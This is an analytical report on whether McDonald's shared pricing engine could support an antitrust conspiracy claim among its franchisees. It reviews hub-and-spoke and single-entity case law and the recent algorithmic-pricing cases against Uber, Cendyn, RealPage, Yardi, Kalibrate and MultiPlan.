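An agreement should also raise prices at firms without the software, but Harrington considers this a weaker sign because those firms may take time to react. In this example, they raise prices by only 2 cents when half the market uses the software. Comparing users' prices with other firms' could mislead if firms with unusually low costs were more likely to buy the software, because those firms might still charge less than the rest.

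Pricing software can still cause harm when firms adopt it independently. In the same model, the developer makes prices rise more sharply when demand is strong than competing firms would. Harrington (2020), in *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, found an anticompetitive effect even when only one firm adopted an outside developer's algorithm. He has disclosed that a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company retained him after he had begun the study that proposes the test.

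Because McDonald's doesn't make its money by selling software, it might design the engine to take account of several restaurants without any agreement among their owners. Or it might keep prices low to protect its own income even if the owners had an agreement. Either possibility would make the link between adoption and prices much harder to interpret.

Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, also suggests auditing the algorithm itself by checking whether a higher adoption rate makes it recommend higher prices in a large share of market conditions. An expert with access to the McDonald's engine could run a similar test on a pair of neighbouring restaurants. The expert could increase the profit per sale entered for one restaurant, leave the demand data unchanged, and see whether the recommended price for the other changed. If the engine maximized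 each restaurant's profit separately, this increase would not directly raise the second restaurant's recommended price. The expert would have to hold the first restaurant's price fixed, since competitors also respond to each other's prices.

### What can be carried over to McDonald's

The apartment study is the best guide to what a shared pricing adviser might do, because landlords, like franchisees, are separate businesses that provide private data and can reject the advice. Its finding that software can both make prices more responsive and raise markups is plausible for restaurants too. Some of the engine's recent recommendations to cut prices could therefore reflect weaker demand, but they would not rule out coordination.

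The $25 estimate can't be used to predict the size of an overcharge on burgers. Apartment buildings are often nearly full, so a landlord who undercuts a neighbour has few empty units to offer new tenants. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue, in work described by PYMNTS, that this could explain why the estimated effect on rents is small. Restaurants can usually make more burgers, so they might gain more than landlords would by agreeing not to undercut each other. But McDonald's restaurants also compete with other burger chains that don't use its engine, and McDonald's itself usually wants lower prices than its franchisees do.

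The petrol results depend on speed. A station with pricing software can match a competitor's cut almost immediately, but guidance that arrives a few times a year is too slow for that. If a franchisee lowered the price of fries, any punishment would have to come from McDonald's or from other owners. It also matters how often recommended prices are accepted. About a third of the McDonald's system departed from them for the under-$3 menu, a much larger share than the 10% to 20% of recommendations that apartment managers reportedly reject, though the two figures measure different things.

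The studies' methods may be more useful than their numbers. Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer buildings' costs from their rents, and the result depends on whether they modelled renters' choices correctly. An economist who obtained the profit-and-loss statements and sales records that McDonald's holds could compare restaurants' actual margins with those that independent and joint pricing would produce.

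## Whether separately owned restaurants agreed with one another

The plaintiffs would have to prove that the owners had agreed on something, even if an economist showed that neighbouring McDonald's restaurants charge what a single owner of both would charge. Competitors who watch each other closely can end up with high or identical prices without any agreement, and Section 1 doesn't apply to that.

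Using the same software isn't an agreement either. If every ice-cream stand on a beach buys the same weather forecast, they may all raise their prices before a hot weekend without promising one another anything. National Law Review describes how each McDonald's franchisee could similarly send in sales data, receive advice meant to increase revenue and choose whether to follow it, with no understanding among the owners even if nearly all of them used the engine. An appeals court rejected the case against the Las Vegas hotels for a similar reason.

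The plaintiffs don't need to prove an agreement at the start of the case, but their complaint must contain enough facts to suggest one and to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will produce evidence of it. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a case about telephone companies that stayed out of each other's territories. Facts that lawful self-interest would explain equally well are not enough.

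### Whether a franchise chain is one firm

A firm can't conspire with itself, so the Section 1 claims would fail if McDonald's persuaded the judge that it and its franchisees count as a single firm.

The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. They are legally separate companies, but the parent already controls the subsidiary, so a joint decision takes no independent competitor out of the market. The same reasoning covers a franchisee who owns several McDonald's restaurants through separate companies. It doesn't obviously cover McDonald's and its franchisees, because McDonald's doesn't own their businesses.

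In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Court considered the 32 teams of the National Football League, which also have separate owners and a shared brand. The teams had set up a joint company to license their logos, which gave Reebok the exclusive right to put the logos on hats. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence, sued. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lower courts ruled for the league, likening the teams to divisions of one company because they have to cooperate to produce football games.

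The U.S. Supreme Court (2010) unanimously disagreed, describing each football team as a substantial business with its own owner and managers, and as a potential competitor of the others in licensing logos. The Court asked whether the agreement joined separate economic actors with separate interests, and so deprived the market of independent decisions. A court must apply this test to the particular decision in dispute. Teams must agree on a schedule, and a summary of the ruling on FindLaw notes that antitrust law leaves room for them to cooperate when they need to. But they don't need to sell hats together to play each other, just as McDonald's restaurants don't need to charge the same price to use the same Big Mac recipe.

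A federal appeals court in Atlanta applied this test to Burger King in 2022. The chain's standard franchise agreement had barred each restaurant from hiring another Burger King's workers until six months after they left. Jarvis Arrington, a line cook in Illinois, and two other workers sued, saying the ban held down their pay. According to Troutman's *No-Poach Franchise Case Dismissed Under Single-Entity Rule*, Burger King cited a 1993 appeals decision and remarks in a Florida ruling to argue that it and its franchisees were a single enterprise. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case.

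The appeals court reversed him. Judge Rosenbaum's opinion in *Arrington v. Burger King Worldwide, Inc* (2022) relied heavily on Burger King's own documents. The franchise agreement gave each franchisee the sole right to hire workers and set their wages. In its disclosure document, Burger King warned franchisees that they might face competition from each other and from the restaurants it owned. Franchisees also recruited in different ways, and one offered managers the use of a Jeep Wrangler or a Chevy Camaro for a month. Rosenbaum concluded that the workers had plausibly alleged joint action. She left it to the trial court to decide whether the ban was unreasonable and which legal test to apply.

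McDonald's is in much the same position, with menu prices in place of wages. It calls its franchisees independent contractors, gives them no exclusive territory, warns them that they may be competitors and insists that they set their own prices. The different prices Michael Thomas found near his home do little to prove collusion, but they help him on this point because they suggest that the owners make their own decisions.

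The Atlanta ruling doesn't bind a judge in Chicago. But Lathrop GPM reported that many other courts had considered class actions over franchise hiring bans, and none had accepted the single-firm argument. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Chicago, has revived a similar suit against McDonald's.

McDonald's statements about its restaurants to the Federal Trade Commission also make the argument difficult. In the 2023 submission that Thomas quotes, McDonald's credits competition from nearby locations with keeping franchisees' quality up. According to Restaurant Business, McDonald's also said in a 14-page comment to the commission that year, apparently the same document, that its model limits free-riding and lets franchisees, suppliers and the company cooperate. Restaurants that cooperate on the brand and compete for customers are a lot like the football teams in *American Needle*.

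McDonald's therefore seems more likely to make the argument that Daniel Francis made to Claims Journal, that its restaurants compete with other chains and not with each other. This is different from claiming to be one firm. Separate owners of a McDonald's in Maine and one in Arizona could make an agreement, but it would not restrict competition between the two restaurants because there is none. The 2023 submission is evidence that McDonald's restaurants in the same town do compete with each other, though the evidence is stronger for quality than for price.

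### Hubs, spokes and the missing rim

Plaintiffs who prove that the owners could agree with each other must still prove that they did. Each franchisee's contract with McDonald's is a vertical agreement. A hub-and-spoke conspiracy also requires an understanding among the competitors themselves, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel. The competitors can reach that understanding without meeting or speaking.

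In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the hub was a Texas cinema operator. Its manager wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to stop supplying their best films to cheaper cinemas that charged less than 25 cents in the evening or showed the films as part of a double bill. Each letter named all eight distributors, so each could see that its competitors had received the same request. A distributor that imposed these terms alone risked losing business to the other seven, but that risk was small if all eight imposed them. The distributors largely complied. Although there was no direct evidence that they had discussed the plan among themselves, the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each had taken part knowing that the plan called for joint action.

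*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) matters more for McDonald's because it comes from the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions the Chicago judge must follow. Toys "R" Us was worried about competition from warehouse clubs such as Costco, so it pressed toy makers, including Mattel and Hasbro, not to sell the clubs the same toys that it stocked. The clubs were a growing source of sales, and a toy maker that complied on its own would have lost business to its rivals. The toy makers wanted to know that their competitors were doing the same, and the chain passed assurances between them. The court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that Toys "R" Us had organised an agreement among the toy makers themselves.

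The same court found no agreement among the distributors in *Marion Healthcare v. Becton Dickinson* (2020). Small healthcare providers in Marion, Illinois, alleged that Becton Dickinson, a manufacturer with about 60% of the syringe market, had conspired with purchasing groups and four distributors to keep its prices high. But the distributors simply bought and sold at prices the purchasing groups had negotiated. The providers hadn't alleged that the distributors coordinated with each other, or even knowingly acted alike.

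When the court let the providers try again, they dropped the claim of a horizontal agreement and alleged two vertical ones, each between the manufacturer and a single distributor. They also alleged that the distributors had done more than their contracts required to promote the manufacturer's products, for example by placing sales staff with providers. In *Marion Diagnostic Center, LLC v. Becton Dickinson & Company*, Judge St. Eve (2022) answered that a distributor has its own lawful reasons to encourage sales of a leading brand, and that manufacturers and distributors often have legitimate reasons to discuss prices. The court upheld the dismissal.

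The McDonald's plaintiffs start from a better position than the healthcare providers, because franchisees do set the prices that customers pay. But showing that all of them deal with McDonald's won't be enough. To connect the franchisees to each other, the plaintiffs need to allege facts that make it plausible that each franchisee:

- knew that other franchisees supplied nonpublic data to the engine
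- knew that they received recommendations from it
- joined on the understanding that they would take part too.

The easy part should be proving that owners knew the recommendations used data from other owners' restaurants. McDonald's allegedly requires every restaurant to use its point-of-sale system, and its marketing chief has said publicly that the recommendations draw on millions of transactions. An owner would realise that most of those took place at other people's restaurants.

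The plaintiffs will have more trouble showing that the owners had an understanding with one another. McDonald's has sometimes addressed all its US franchisees at once, as the cinema manager addressed the distributors. In December 2025 it told them that it would assess their use of its pricing tools, and each owner could assume that the others had received the same message. But McDonald's was asking for better value, and the message came more than six years after the alleged conspiracy began.

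A more suggestive example dates from about 2009, when the National Leadership Council, a group of McDonald's owners, encouraged other owners to take pricing advice from the same firm, Revenue Management Solutions. But that was a decade before the alleged conspiracy began, and it concerned a different adviser. A similar message about the current pricing engine would be far stronger evidence of an agreement among owners than anything now public.

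### Uber's drivers and their shared algorithm

In the closest earlier case, Spencer Meyer, an Uber passenger from Connecticut, sued Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, in December 2015. Uber maintained that its drivers were independent businesses and that it only supplied an app. Meyer accepted this description and argued that the drivers were therefore competitors who had all agreed to charge the fares set by one algorithm, including "surge" fares of up to ten times the normal rate when demand was high.

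Kalanick asked the court to dismiss the case. He argued that each driver had independently decided to sign up because Uber found passengers and handled payment, and that using the algorithm was just a condition of the deal. He called a conspiracy among hundreds of thousands of drivers "wildly implausible".

In *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss a claim that Uber's drivers had conspired to fix fares. He relied on *Interstate Circuit* and a 2015 appeals decision about Apple's e-book deals with publishers. On the facts alleged, each driver agreed to Uber's fares with a clear understanding that all the others were doing the same. A driver who gave up the freedom to offer cheaper rides might lose work to drivers who kept it, but not if every driver gave it up. That gave the drivers a common motive to conspire, even if they also valued Uber's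 other services. Rakoff thought that smartphones had made it possible to organise a conspiracy among so many drivers. He wrote that courts should judge agreements by "practical realities" and not by "technical niceties".

Meyer had some evidence of contact between drivers. Uber held events for them, including a picnic in Oregon in September 2015 that more than 150 drivers attended with their families. Meyer also alleged that New York drivers had joined together in September 2014 to negotiate higher fares for two of Uber's services, and that Uber had agreed. Rakoff said this supported the claim of a horizontal agreement, though he acknowledged the allegations were not extensive. He let that claim proceed, along with a separate claim of vertical agreements between Kalanick and each driver.

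McDonald's franchisees also deal with headquarters as a group. They elect an internal body, the National Franchisee Leadership Alliance, which has considerable input into changes such as restaurant remodelling, according to Restaurant Business. The combo discount that McDonald's agreed with its US franchisees suggests that they can settle some pricing questions collectively, as the New York drivers allegedly did. But the drivers wanted higher fares, not a discount for customers.

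Kalanick had occasionally driven for Uber, and Rakoff treated him as a member of the alleged agreement among drivers as well as its organiser. McDonald's runs about 700 restaurants itself, so the plaintiffs can similarly argue that it both joined and organised the alleged agreement among restaurants.

The greatest difference is how freely prices could vary. Uber's contract described its fare as "recommended", as OnLabor noted, but Rakoff assumed for the purposes of his ruling that drivers had no practical way to charge anything else, so each driver could count on the others to charge the same fare. McDonald's franchisees can enter a different price, and about a third of the system departed from the recommended prices for the under-$3 menu. An owner who knew this could not be confident that another restaurant would follow the engine's recommendations. However, both McDonald's suits allege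 that competitors pooled private sales records, which Meyer's case didn't depend on.

Meyer's case never went to trial. Uber's terms of service required users to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and barred them from bringing class actions. Meyer had sued only Kalanick, but Uber later became a defendant too, and both asked the court to enforce the arbitration clause. According to JD Supra, Rakoff refused in 2016, an appeals court overturned his decision in August 2017, and the case then went to arbitration.

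After a three-day hearing in October 2019, *Claimant Spencer Meyer's Post-Hearing Brief* (Feldman, Mendolera and Schmidt, 2019) asked the arbitrator to imagine 100 competing Uber drivers in a smoke-filled room. It argued that they would probably never agree on a basic fare, because some would be content with Uber's current fare and others would think it too low. But they would all vote to turn on surge pricing, as long as nobody could opt out and undercut the rest. The brief argued that a company breaks the law when it invites competitors to do through an app what they would have been tempted to do in that room.

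In February 2020 the arbitrator, Les Weinstein, ruled that Meyer should "take nothing". Meyer asked the court to set the award aside because Weinstein had said at the hearing that he would need security if he ruled Uber illegal, and had allegedly taken a photograph of Kalanick. Rakoff (2020), in *Meyer v. Kalanick*, decided the remark was a joke and that Meyer had in any case objected too late. Meyer didn't argue that the award had disregarded the law, so the judge had no reason to reconsider whether the drivers had conspired.

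The 2016 ruling is therefore useful to the McDonald's plaintiffs, but it is fairly weak precedent. It is one trial judge's view of what Meyer had alleged, no appeals court reviewed it, and it doesn't bind a judge in Chicago. The arbitrator's award decided only Meyer's own dispute. McDonald's could try to move claims to arbitration, as Uber did, if customers ordered through its app and accepted terms that required it, but customers who pay at the counter don't normally accept any terms.

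If the owners of the two neighbouring restaurants in the earlier example met in a smoke-filled room, both would vote for a McDonald's engine that moved them from $4.00 to $4.50, because each would earn $25 a day more. They would vote against one that recommended price cuts to increase McDonald's sales. The argument therefore fits the large increases that the engine reportedly recommended during and after the pandemic much better than its recent cuts.

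### An agreement to pool data

The plaintiffs' alternative theory is that the owners agreed to take part in the system, whatever prices they charged. National Law Review explains that under this theory, each owner knowingly contributes nonpublic data to a common pool and receives advice shaped by competitors' data. A federal court in Washington state accepted a similar theory against landlords at the motion-to-dismiss stage in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* (2024).

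The missing acceptance rate matters less under this theory, because an owner who rejects every recommendation has still supplied data that helps the engine advise a nearby restaurant. The third of the system that departed from the under-$3 prices would be as much a part of the pool as the rest.

But sending in sales data may show only that an owner is complying with the franchise contract. Unlike a landlord, who can choose whether to give a software company its rents, a McDonald's owner has to send in sales data to run a McDonald's, and may have signed the contract long before the engine existed. The National Owners Association, the independent franchisee group, told the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 that franchisees negotiate "nearly none" of the terms, according to Restaurant Business.

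An owner's decision to use the pricing tools is stronger evidence of an agreement, especially if it came before January 2026, when McDonald's added its value standard. If the tools were optional until then, the owners who used them chose to take advice that drew on their competitors' records. But they could have done so because the advice was good, regardless of what other owners did, so the plaintiffs would still need evidence of an understanding. Even if the plaintiffs proved an agreement to share data, they would normally also have to prove that it harmed competition.

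### Advice that pays and orders from headquarters

McDonald's has two explanations for why franchisees follow the pricing engine's advice, and neither requires any understanding between owners. The advice may be profitable for each owner separately, or owners may follow it to keep McDonald's happy.

The two-restaurant example shows how to test the explanation that owners follow the advice because it is profitable. In that example, an owner who follows the engine's advice and raises the price from $4.00 to $4.50 alone loses $50 a day, and might well want some assurance first that the neighbour would do the same. At the busy junction, where demand is stronger, an owner who makes the same increase alone earns $375 a day instead of $350, and so would welcome the advice whatever the neighbour did.

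The recommendation is the same in both places, so it can't show by itself why an owner accepted it, but McDonald's sales records might. They should show how much business restaurants lost when they raised a price and their neighbours didn't. If owners kept accepting increases that lost money unless others raised prices too, the judge would have a reason to infer an understanding like the one among the toy makers. The innocent explanation would be much stronger if most increases were profitable for an owner acting alone.

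Pressure from headquarters could also explain why an owner would accept a loss. At the ordinary pair of restaurants, an owner who follows the engine's advice when the other does not loses $18,250 a year. If ignoring the advice for the year before a renewal decision had an expected cost of $20,000, as in the earlier renewal example, the owner would do better to follow it, even if the restaurant across town did not.

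The franchisees' accounts of phone calls and pressure sound damaging to McDonald's, but they could weaken the claim that the restaurants conspired with each other. An owner who promises under pressure to charge the recommended price has still made an agreement with McDonald's. That agreement is purely vertical unless McDonald's itself runs the restaurant next door. The owner has promised the neighbour nothing and may not care what the neighbour does.

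If the plaintiffs proved only vertical agreements, they would probably face a more demanding legal test, and their case might also split into separate claims over each agreement. In the second Marion case, the healthcare providers had bought from only one of the two distributors. Once they stopped alleging a single conspiracy, St. Eve held that they couldn't sue the other. By the same reasoning, a customer who has eaten only at one owner's restaurants in Illinois might have no claim over a separate agreement between McDonald's and an owner in Texas. Thomas wants to represent customers across the country, so he has a strong reason to allege one agreement that covers all the restaurants.

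Pressure on restaurant owners doesn't rule out a horizontal agreement among them. Toys "R" Us put heavy pressure on toy makers, who still wanted to know what their rivals would do. The plaintiffs would benefit most from finding evidence in McDonald's records that restaurant owners did too. A message from a pricing consultant assuring a hesitant owner that the other restaurants in town had already accepted the increase would help the plaintiffs more than evidence of many threatening phone calls.

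## How courts have ruled on shared pricing software in other industries

Plaintiffs rarely have a message like that when they sue. They usually know from press reports and marketing material that competitors use the same software, and a judge has to decide whether the other facts they allege make an agreement plausible. Most rulings so far concern allegations rather than proof. Private plaintiffs filed dozens of these cases in 2025, over housing, hotels, health care, mortgage lending and equipment rental, according to Bloomberg Law's *Algorithmic Price-Setting Gets Antitrust Scrutiny Across Sectors* (2025).

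### The Las Vegas hotels

Cendyn Group sells software that forecasts demand for hotel rooms and recommends prices. Guests sued over its use on the Las Vegas Strip and, separately, in Atlantic City. As of August 2026, those two cases had produced the only federal appeals court rulings on pricing algorithms.

In the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the software and follow its recommendations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). The trial judge dismissed the case in May 2024, calling it a "fatal defect" that the guests had not plausibly alleged that confidential information passed from one hotel to another through the algorithm.

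On appeal, the guests dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other. According to Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026), they argued only that the hotels' separate software licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for Nevada and other western states, rejected this argument in August 2025. The licences did not require a hotel to charge any particular rate, coordinate with competitors or compete less in any other way, so it mattered little how often the hotels followed the software's recommendations.

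Kelley Drye notes that the court said its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared competitors' confidential data among its customers. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

*Gibson*, the Las Vegas hotel case, would be a serious obstacle if the McDonald's plaintiffs could show only that each owner had a contract with McDonald's. A franchise contract that leaves the owner free to set prices looks much like a licence that leaves a hotel free to set room rates. But the plaintiffs also allege pooling of confidential data, which was absent in *Gibson*.

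### The Atlantic City casino-hotels

On 29 July 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City guests' case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The court covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

The guests alleged that Cendyn's Rainmaker software continuously collected current room prices and occupancy directly from each casino-hotel's systems. It combined these nonpublic figures with the same data from competing hotels, calculated an "optimal" rate several times a day and automatically loaded that rate into the hotel's system. Hotels could change the rate only through an override meant for "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode the software.

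The hotels allegedly charged the recommended price 90% of the time, but that figure comes from Cendyn and covers its clients generally, including the defendants, so the figure for Atlantic City could be different. A high acceptance rate is also easier to reach when the software enters the price itself, because a manager accepts it by doing nothing. A McDonald's owner apparently has to choose to adopt a recommended price.

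The trial judge, Karen Williams, had dismissed the case in September 2024. She noted that the hotels had signed up for Rainmaker at different times over a 14-year period, that they kept the final say over their prices, and that the guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. She concluded that the alleged hub-and-spoke conspiracy lacked a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves.

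Judge Theodore McKee, writing for the appeals court, disagreed on each point. He reasoned that the dates when the hotels signed up mattered little because the guests' claim concerned the hotels' continuing use of the software from 2018 onward. He added that a program that learns from data might become a means of collusion only later, as more competitors contribute to it. This reasoning could help the McDonald's plaintiffs, who allege a conspiracy starting in 2019, although McDonald's says it has used an AI-enhanced tool since before then.

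McKee found that the guests had alleged enough about the data. Williams had wanted more detail about how the algorithm exchanged information, but McKee thought that meant asking outsiders to explain proprietary software before discovery. Thomas has had no discovery either and would benefit if a Chicago judge took the same view.

The hotels' final say over prices didn't defeat the claim either, because competitors who agree on prices are fixing them even if they sometimes charge different ones. But McKee acknowledged that such a claim might well fail if the alleged conspirators routinely departed from the recommended prices. The McDonald's plaintiffs have no acceptance rate comparable to Cendyn's 90%, and the departures from the under-$3 menu's recommended prices would weaken their case.

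### Why the court inferred an agreement

Parallel prices alone don't prove an agreement, so courts look for additional facts, called plus factors. Three common ones are a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm competing on its own, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances.

The Atlantic City guests alleged that the hotels had lost money for years after the 2008 recession and wanted to recover it. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' room revenue rose by about 22% while occupancy fell by 8%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. US consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same period, so the real increase was smaller. Hard Rock, which opened its hotel in 2018, didn't fit this pattern, because its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

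McKee gave more weight to the economics of casinos. A guest who gambles can be worth more than the price of the room, so a casino-hotel with empty rooms has an unusually strong reason to cut its rates. The defendants allegedly kept to Rainmaker's rates instead. McKee wrote that the court could "think of no other explanation" than collusion, which seems too strong. The industry reports he cited show rooms growing from about 11% of casino-hotel revenue in 2017 to 19% in 2019, so the hotels may each have decided to rely less on gambling.

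A McDonald's owner has an incentive to keep burgers cheap because people who come in for a burger also buy fries and drinks. That incentive is much weaker than a casino hotel's incentive to keep room rates low to attract gamblers.

The guests also had statements from Cendyn, including a former vice-president's encouragement to hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" of fierce competition. The company allegedly led discussions with hotel executives about avoiding price wars. Each hotel allegedly knew that its recommended rates drew on the others' private data, and that the others knew it too. No comparable talk of price wars has emerged from McDonald's, which has mostly urged owners to offer better value in its messages to them over the past year.

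The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked the court whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. McKee agreed that they would not, if each station did so independently. For Rainmaker, he relied on an argument by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She thought that if "a guy named Bob" can't legally collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either.

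McDonald's could argue that it already had its restaurants' sales data. McKee saw few legitimate reasons for hotels to let competitors benefit from their private data, but a franchisor that charges a percentage of sales has to know what its restaurants sell. It needs only total sales to calculate that fee. It could have other legitimate uses for records of how many Big Macs each restaurant sold, such as planning supplies, but these would not justify using different owners' records to set their prices jointly.

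### How far the two appeals courts disagree

Law firms have described the Atlantic City ruling as a break with the Las Vegas one, as Arnold & Porter does in the title of *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the Atlantic City ruling may lead the Supreme Court to take up the issue.

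The Third and Ninth Circuit rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts answered different questions about different allegations. The Third Circuit ruled on an alleged agreement among hotels, a claim the Las Vegas guests had dropped before their appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Third Circuit plaintiffs also alleged that data was pooled, which the Ninth Circuit had said might change its analysis. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement can survive if plaintiffs allege that competitors contributed sensitive nonpublic data for the software to use in its recommendations, and fail otherwise.

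Judges still disagree about how much detail plaintiffs must give. Judge Williams thought the Atlantic City complaint was substantially similar to the Las Vegas one, but the appeals court found that the Atlantic City complaint alleged data pooling throughout. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several other trial judges had dismissed claims over pricing software. A strict judge might ask the McDonald's plaintiffs to explain how sales at one restaurant affect the price recommended to another, and no public document shows how they do.

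### RealPage and Yardi

The litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software has gone on longer and produced more settlements. Landlords gave RealPage data on the rents in signed leases, discounts, occupancy, lease terms, and expiry dates, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*. RealPage used this data to recommend rents to them and their competitors, and landlords reportedly accepted most of the recommendations.

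Renters' suits from around the country went to one federal judge in Nashville, Waverly Crenshaw, who allowed the main claims to proceed in December 2023. He was most persuaded by the allegation that each landlord gave RealPage private data knowing that its competitors did the same and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend rents. McDonald's franchise owners allegedly have similar knowledge but less choice about supplying the data.

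RealPage denies breaking antitrust law. It has settled some of the claims, and others continue. In October 2026 Crenshaw's court was considering another possible settlement. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that state attorneys general could object to the terms but not join the talks. Because of the renters' earlier settlements, the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District's own case was scheduled for a jury trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

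The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit the following January. RealPage and four of the managers have since settled with the department. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, settled most recently, in July 2026. Its proposed settlement, which needs a judge's approval, would bar the company from using pricing software that relies on competitors' nonpublic data or pools such data across buildings with different owners. It would also bar the company from attending RealPage meetings of competing landlords. These terms would last five years, or three if the department decided it no longer needed to supervise the company.

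The Justice Department alleged that businesses had opted into collusion by adopting the software, but Willow Bridge settled without admitting anything, and no court ruled on the claim. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* wrongly describes this allegation as something the department "found". The settlement is more useful as an example of what an order against McDonald's might require. Under the same terms, McDonald's could give each owner advice based on that owner's own sales and on public menu prices, but it couldn't use private records from another owner's restaurant.

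Yardi Systems sells competing software to landlords. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle refused in December 2024 to dismiss renters' claims that landlords had given Yardi sensitive data and received recommended rents in return. He found an agreement plausible because the landlords had allegedly accepted Yardi's invitation to trade their data for the ability to charge more. He considered their decision to take part more important than how often they followed the recommendations.

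In March 2026 the court dismissed ten out-of-state defendants from the Yardi case because it had no jurisdiction over them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026). Thomas has avoided that problem by suing only McDonald's, which has its headquarters in Chicago, and not its franchisees.

Yardi won a separate case in California state court, *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, in October 2025. The judge ruled for the company before trial because the evidence showed that its software did not use other landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. The McDonald's plaintiffs could likewise survive a motion to dismiss and then lose their best argument once an expert examined the pricing software.

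### The Kalibrate petrol suit

Drivers in California sued over Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing program, on 22 June 2026. They allege that petrol stations hand over private data on their costs and sales volumes, and that the software helps them charge more and warns them against undercutting each other (Rico, 2026, *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*). The defendants, which include Marathon, Circle K, BP and Walmart, together run more than 1,700 stations in the state. The case, brought under California antitrust law, is too new to provide a precedent.

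Kalibrate allegedly has a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices by a large amount at about the same time. The tool resembles the 30% rule that the Thomas complaint alleges McDonald's uses, though the McDonald's rule would work more gradually.

The complaint cites research that found average increases of about 6 cents a gallon, and up to 30 cents where many stations use such software. It also estimates that each extra cent costs California drivers $134 million a year. A 6-cent increase at every station in the state would therefore cost drivers about $800 million a year, but the proposed class covers only drivers who bought from stations using Kalibrate.

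### Two cases in the Chicago court

The federal district court in Chicago already has two large cases about shared price information. One is *In re MultiPlan*, in which out-of-network doctors and hospitals allege that competing insurers gave confidential claims data to MultiPlan, a data company now called Claritev, and used its recommendations to pay them less. The insurers are buyers who allegedly conspired to lower prices, and antitrust law forbids price-fixing by competing buyers as well as by competing sellers.

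King & Spalding's *MultiPlan Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Survive Motion to Dismiss* (2025) reports that on 3 June 2025 Judge Matthew Kennelly denied the motions to dismiss the antitrust claims against defendants including Aetna, Cigna and UnitedHealth. Discovery was under way by April 2026, according to *Rule 26F Report* (2026), a filing in a similar case against Zelis, another company that reprices medical bills. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reported that at the end of March a Massachusetts judge had allowed the Zelis case to proceed.

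The MultiPlan defendants then tried to argue that the doctors and hospitals should recover less, or nothing, because they had billed improperly. On 24 June 2026, Kennelly refused to let them add this defence, according to the *MultiPlan Litigation Update* from the Michigan State Medical Society, which is one of the plaintiffs. As HFMA explains the ruling, insurers couldn't respond by fixing prices together, even if the doctors and hospitals had billed improperly.

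In the other Chicago case, construction equipment rental companies including United Rentals, Sunbelt and Herc allegedly shared internal data through Rouse Services, which returned benchmark prices, much as Agri Stats did for meat processors. According to Lockridge Grindal Nauen's *Construction Equipment Rental Antitrust Litigation*, one rental executive said "We're all using the same data" and another said that Rouse had "essentially standardized a lot of price competition". Lockridge, which represents plaintiffs, chose the quotations. They show that the companies knew their competitors used Rouse, which is easier to establish than an agreement to charge the prices Rouse recommended.

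The defendants asked Judge Sara Ellis to dismiss the case in January 2026. They argued that the complaint contained no facts suggesting they had ever communicated about their pricing decisions, directly or through Rouse (MLex, *Rouse Services, construction equipment companies move to dismiss US price-fixing claims*, 2026). They also said that Rouse gives a wide range of prices (Perlman, *Equipment Rental Cos. Ask To Toss Pricing Software Claims*, 2026).

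At a hearing on 28 July, the judge seemed to doubt that Rouse could stop the companies from using its data independently. *Ill. Judge Questions Construction Rental Antitrust Case* (Wood, 2026) reported no decision at the hearing. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings, and this hearing took place the day before the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case.

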